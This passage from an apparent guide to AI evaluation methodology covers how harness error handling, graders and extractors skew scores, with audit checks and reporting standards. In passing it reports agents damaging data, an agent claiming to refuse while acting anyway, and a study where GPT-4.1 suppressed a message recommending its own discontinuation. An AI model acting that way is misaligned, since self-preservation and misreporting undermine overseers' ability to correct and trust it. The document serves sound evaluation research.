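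How a harness handles errors also changes the measured damage rate. Nine of the ten damaging runs in which Mistral reassigned cases ended in an error after the agent had already changed the data. AgentRelBench counts these nine runs as damaging, so it reports a damage rate of ten in 16, or 62.5%. A harness that dropped all runs with errors would report one in seven, or 14%, and one that treated them as harmless would report one in 16, or 6%.

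The smallest model did damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and the most capable model did damage on one. Lack of ability may have caused the difference, though the models also differ in their training. An agent with write access can do damage by mistake in ways a chatbot can't. In tests with harmful requests, lack of ability can have the opposite effect and make a model seem safer.

### Which way each rule pushes

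Graders can differ in whether they count nonsense as safe or harmful. The StrongREJECT prompt reproduced in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the lowest harm grade to any response that "refuses or fails to assist", so incoherent text passes as safe. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) adds a separate class for nonsense, out of concern that a grader without one might judge incoherent responses harmful.

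The table lists the usual direction of the error when an evaluator wants to know how often a model causes harm:

| Rule | Effect on measured risk |
|---|---|
| Count empty responses and crashes as safe | Too low |
| Drop runs that end in an error | Too low if the harm came before the error |
| Log failed calls as violations, as happened in MANGO Arena | Too high |
| Count a refusal as a failed episode | Too high where refusing is the safe outcome |
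| Count incapable answers as safe | Accurate for this model, but too low as a forecast for a more capable one |
| Count every response without a refusal phrase as harmful | Too high |
| Count every response with a refusal phrase as safe | Too low when harmful help follows the phrase |
| Treat a missing grade as safe | Too low |
| Treat a missing grade as harmful | Too high |
| Drop responses the judge won't grade | Too low if it mostly refuses harmful ones |
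| Test each request once | Too low for a user who keeps trying |
| Report the best of many attempts as if it were a single attempt | Too high |
| Grade only the agent's final message | Too low if it claims to have refused but acted anyway |

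## Checking a harness and reporting its score

Most of the faults described so far left traces in saved outputs or logs, but evaluators usually looked for them only after a score seemed wrong. A fixed series of checks can find these faults even when the score looks plausible. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute, because the last one can need as much as the original run.

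| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the extractor on outputs with known answers | Formats it can't read, and wrong or hedged answers it accepts |
| 2. Reproduce a published score | A wrong prompt template, setting, cap or answer key |
| 3. Count outcomes by type and by model | Refusals, cut-off responses or malformed outputs concentrated in one model |
| 4. Read a sample of each type | Outcomes under the wrong label, and faulty test items |
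| 5. Test whether errors depend on the model's behavior | Lost runs that would have scored differently from the rest |
| 6. Rescore the saved outputs under other reasonable rules | Rankings that hold under only one rule |
| 7. Rerun what the saved outputs can't settle | Effects of caps, time limits, stop sequences and lost settings |

### Before the full run

A test set for the extractor needs correct answers in several formats, as well as wrong answers, hedges, refusals and cut-off responses. If it held only correct answers, a grader that accepted everything would pass. The test set should also include real outputs from every model being compared, because models format their answers differently.

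*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes faults that researchers found in their own checks of benchmarks. They had varied the format of test items to see how models reacted, but the variations also changed how many outputs their regular expression could parse, so their results partly reflected changes in parsing. They propose scoring with a regular expression only if it can parse at least 95% of outputs. That is a sensible minimum, but when two models are less than five points apart, the unparsed outputs could still account for the difference.

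Another fault in the same audit meant that changing the labels of the answer options had no effect. One part of the researchers' code used the new labels, but the scoring code built its own prompt without them. Checking only the first part would have suggested that the change had worked, so evaluators should save the exact text that reaches the model. Transcripts can also help confirm a change. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) removed the images from a test of vision models, then looked for remarks by the models that no image was present.

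The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to try a small subset of items before the full run. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, show what such a trial can reveal. They gave a small model 65 math problems under six conditions, with output capped at 32 tokens. Their first instruction allowed the model to continue its derivation, and none of the 390 responses contained a valid final answer. When they asked for a single line with only the answer, 389 of the 390 responses were readable. Testing the extractor alone would not have revealed the problem, which was that the first instruction didn't suit the cap.

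### Reproducing a published score

In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues checked their harness by running NVIDIA's own assistant model on six benchmarks with published scores. Their scores differed from the published ones by between 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.7 points on AA-LCR, a test of questions about long documents. The 2.7-point gap is no sign of a fault, because AA-LCR has only 100 items, which gives a score of 63% a standard error of almost five points, and Huang and colleagues used a different judge from the official one.

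This check covers only models that format their answers as NVIDIA's does. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 48.3% on GPQA Diamond after the project's first stage and 4.7% after the second, under the same scoring code. Each test produced 1,584 answers (198 questions, each in eight option orders). The required "Answer:" line was missing from 80 answers after the first stage and 1,435 after the second. About half of the answers with the line were correct at each stage, roughly 765 of 1,504 and then 74 of 149. The model had probably stopped using the required format rather than lost its knowledge of science, although the 149 answers with the line may not be typical of the rest.

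If the evaluator can't reproduce a published score, the published score may be the wrong one. Epoch AI tested how often this happens by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
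| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. This is good evidence that competent teams can get similar scores from different harnesses, at least on a simple multiple-choice test. It doesn't rule out small exaggerations, because Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so its test would miss most differences below about four points. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores reported higher ones than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. (The Mistral score comes from a third party that the company endorsed.) That difference could be due to chance, or developers may have chosen settings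 that suit their models.

Independent evaluations sometimes don't reproduce a developer's reported score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but it couldn't confirm this because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

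### Counting, reading and rescoring

After the full run, the evaluator counts how many of each model's attempts ended in each of the six ways. A difference between models matters more than a high total. If 4% of every model's outputs are malformed, the ranking is probably unaffected, but rates of 1% for one model and 7% for another could easily decide it.

Evaluators can use the counts to decide which outputs to read. In Huang and Liu's main experiment, 201 first attempts had no readable answer. Inspection showed that 198 of them had hit the output cap, and the other three contained a clear answer in notation that the scorer didn't support. The cap therefore caused almost all of the failures, and a better extractor could have recovered only three answers.

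For answers marked wrong, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates three causes:

- The model made a mistake.
- The grader rejected a correct answer.
- The question or its reference solution is faulty.

Evaluators should read some answers marked correct as well, since reviewing only the failures can only raise the score.

A small sample can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If an evaluator reads 30 randomly chosen outputs of one type and finds no errors, up to about 10% of that type could still be faulty, because at a 10% fault rate a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). When there are only a few dozen malformed outputs, reading all of them is usually worthwhile.

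Rescoring saved answers with a different method shows whether a doubtful scoring rule affects the results. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* graded the same saved answers with a judge model and with exact letter matching. The two methods agreed on every item for two open models. All the disagreement came from gpt-5-nano, which had given unreadable answers to 10% of the items. The shares of items in the audit's categories moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, and no conclusion changed. This check required no new model responses, and it supports the results much more strongly than an assurance that the grader is reliable.

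Saved outputs can't show what a model would have written with a higher token cap or a longer time limit. In the first stage of RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues reran every response that hit the original cap, using a new cap of 65,536 tokens. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 still hit the limit on 19.2% of its answers, so a low cap wasn't the main cause of its unfinished responses. In the second stage, every response had the higher cap from the start, which is a cleaner method because no model gets a second attempt.

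### Did the errors select for outcomes?

The fifth check is the hardest, because a failed run doesn't show what the model would have done. In *Propensity Inference*, for example, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the model, change how often models act against human intentions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. About 6% of samples failed, and another 1% succeeded only after an automatic retry.

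Järviniemi and colleagues argue that these errors matter only if they suppress behavior that would be scored one way more often than behavior that would be scored another. They would worry if a model's output caused the error, for example by crashing the environment, or if errors struck API calls at random. Random errors would be more likely to remove long runs than short ones, and long runs might have different outcomes.

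Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the error messages. Over 95% of the errors came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the key for a model's API, and they came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers infer that most of the failed runs stopped before the model had written anything, so the errors could not have favored particular outcomes.

An outside cause is weak evidence on its own that the failures are independent of the model's behavior, since rate limits and timeouts also come from outside and affect long runs more. The bursts are better evidence, because an outage stops every new run regardless of what the model does. The most direct evidence would be a count of failed runs that contain any model output, which is easy to produce if the harness saves partial transcripts.

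The study's design gives further protection. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the features at random for each sample, so an outage removes runs with and without a threat alike. They also report their effects as odds ratios. Suppose the true odds of bad behavior are *o*₁ with a threat and *o*₀ without one. If errors remove a share *d* of the runs with bad behavior and a share *e* of the others, both odds change by the same factor, which cancels:

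$$\frac{o_1\,(1-d)/(1-e)}{o_0\,(1-d)/(1-e)} = \frac{o_1}{o_0}$$

For example, if a model behaves badly in 20 of 100 runs with a threat and 10 of 100 without one, the odds ratio is (20/80)/(10/90) = 2.25. If errors removed half of the bad runs in both groups, the measured rates would fall to 11.1% and 5.3%, but the odds ratio would still be (10/80)/(5/90) = 2.25. Errors can distort the odds ratio only if they depend on the feature and the behavior together. The amount of irrelevant material is the feature most likely to cause this, because some versions with more of it double the number of emails or triple the number of alerts, which makes API calls larger.

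The argument is weaker for absolute rates. If just under 5% of the errors had other causes, those errors affected up to 0.3% of all samples. That is negligible compared with the overall rate of bad behavior, 21%, but not compared with the rates of the rarest behaviors. For example, GPT-4.1 suppressed a message recommending its own discontinuation in one of 786 runs. If this behavior had also caused two other runs to crash, the true rate would be about three times as high. Järviniemi and colleagues deliberately study relative effects, so such errors hardly affect their conclusions, but they would matter to someone who quoted the individual rates.

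An audit of failed samples also can't find faults in samples that finished. Järviniemi and colleagues occasionally had trouble with the format of tool calls when they ran Gemini and Llama models through OpenRouter. In one setting, the bad behavior is failing to send an email the user requested. If a model tried to send it with a malformed call, the run could finish normally and count as bad behavior. They read enough transcripts to think a major problem of this kind unlikely. Their argument supports the main results well, but an evaluator shouldn't reuse it for a study of rare events without checking at what point the runs failed.

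### A three-point lead that disappears

In an invented example, an evaluator gives two models the same 500 multiple-choice questions. Model A scores 74.0% and model B scores 71.0%. A correctly answers 36 questions that B misses, and B correctly answers 21 that A misses. A paired comparison gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points for the difference, so A's lead looks real.

The outcome counts suggest otherwise, because B has 23 malformed outputs and A has five. The evaluator reads all 28 and finds that most end with `**Answer:** C`, which the extractor can't read because of the bold formatting. The evaluator changes the extraction pattern without looking at the answer key and applies it to all 1,000 outputs. The extractor now reads five more of A's answers and 21 more of B's, and the answers it had already extracted don't change. The evaluator also reruns the three items per model that infrastructure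 errors had interrupted.

| Outcome | A, first count | B, first count | A, after the audit | B, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 370 | 355 | 375 | 374 |
| Wrong | 115 | 112 | 118 | 117 |
| Malformed | 5 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Refusal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut off at the cap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure error | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score on all 500 items** | **74.0%** | **71.0%** | **75.0%** | **74.8%** |

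The new pattern alone reduces the gap from 3.0 points to 0.2. The reruns add two correct answers for each model and leave the gap unchanged. The original confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it did not account for the formatting fault, which lowered B's score systematically.

The evaluator should publish a sentence like this:

> On 500 items, model A scored 75.0% and model B scored 74.8%, a difference of 0.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 2.8). Refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable outputs counted as wrong. These scores follow a correction to the extractor, which recovered five of A's answers and 21 of B's, and reruns of three failed items per model. Before those changes, the scores were 74.0% and 71.0%.

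The interval still includes differences of more than two points in either direction, so it doesn't show that A and B are equally good. The original scores are useful to a buyer whose software needs the exact format.

The evaluator should run the same audit whichever model is ahead. A developer that looks for grading faults only when its own model loses will mostly find faults that lowered that model's score.

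### One harness for all models or the best for each

An evaluator can run every model in the same way or adapt the prompt, settings and scaffold to each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that scoring criteria and graders always be comparable, but that the approach to generating outputs depend on the purpose of the test.

When models are tested with separate harnesses, one may score higher because its evaluators spent more time on its prompt. Using the same harness for every model removes that explanation, and is also cheaper and easier to repeat. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test, and says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models.

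The case for adapting the harness to each model is that a uniform one may happen to suit some models better than others. A model that fails with an unfamiliar tool format might succeed with the one it saw in training. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, learns little about what a model can do from a failure under a poor prompt. Most users also work with products like Claude Code or Codex, and Epoch AI recommends such products for measuring the limits of current models' abilities.

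Adapting the harness can inflate scores even if none of the changes helps. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and each measured score has an independent standard error of two points, the best of the ten will score about three points above their true average by chance. To avoid this, the International Network suggests tuning on one set of items and reporting results from another. As a rough guide, it gives 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, with a standard error of about six points. Tuning on a different benchmark of the same kind is usually better, because all 198 questions can then count toward the final score.

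The choice of harness should depend on the claim. To show that model A is better than model B, an evaluator needs a uniform harness, or at least equal tuning effort for both models. To show that no current model can do a task, the evaluator needs the best available harness for each model. An evaluator who can run both kinds of test should publish both sets of results, since a ranking that holds in both is much more convincing.

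### What a report has to state

Several groups have published reporting standards since 2025. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026. The International Network's document builds on that draft. *EvalCards* (2025) asks evaluators to publish the prompt configuration with each score. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to disclose model versions and prompts, but warns against rejecting studies that can't be perfectly reproduced. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) adds the time of the run and a measure of how much results vary.

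Current practice falls well short of these standards. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, scored papers on five kinds of disclosure. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for classical benchmarks. None of the agent benchmarks fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified the test environment by a tag, which can later point to different files. A hash of the environment's contents would identify the exact version.

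Another team needs at least the following to repeat a test:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name, version, exact code revision and any local changes |
| Model and provider | Model name in the request and in the responses, provider, dates and times |
| Prompt and settings | Full prompt with its template, temperature, reasoning effort and stop sequences |
| Caps and limits | Output cap, time limit, and how many attempts reached each |
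| Retry rule | Which failures the harness retried, how often, and how many items this affected |
| Extractor or judge | The code or pattern, or the judge's exact model and prompt |
| Rule for non-answers | How refusals, malformed outputs, cut-off responses and errors count, with totals for each model |
| Coverage | Number of items scored, and a list of the items left out |
| Uncertainty | Runs per item, the interval, and how the evaluator calculated it |

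An agent test also needs the scaffold's version, the environment's hash, and the guaranteed and maximum memory.

The settings in a request aren't always the ones that took effect. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to test whether the provider accepts, rejects or silently ignores each important setting, instead of relying on the documentation. It also asks them to write "unmeasured" where they don't know. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* project treats an empty field as meaning that the evaluator has made no claim. Writing "unmeasured" is more helpful than leaving the information out, because when a report doesn't mention retries, readers can't tell whether there were none or nobody checked.

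Full logs are more useful than any summary because other people can rescore them under their own rules. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, behind a bot check that helps keep the questions out of training data. For FrontierMath, whose questions are mostly private, it shows the model's work only on ten public ones. Evaluators with private tests can likewise show the model's work on a few public questions and publish outcome counts for the whole set.
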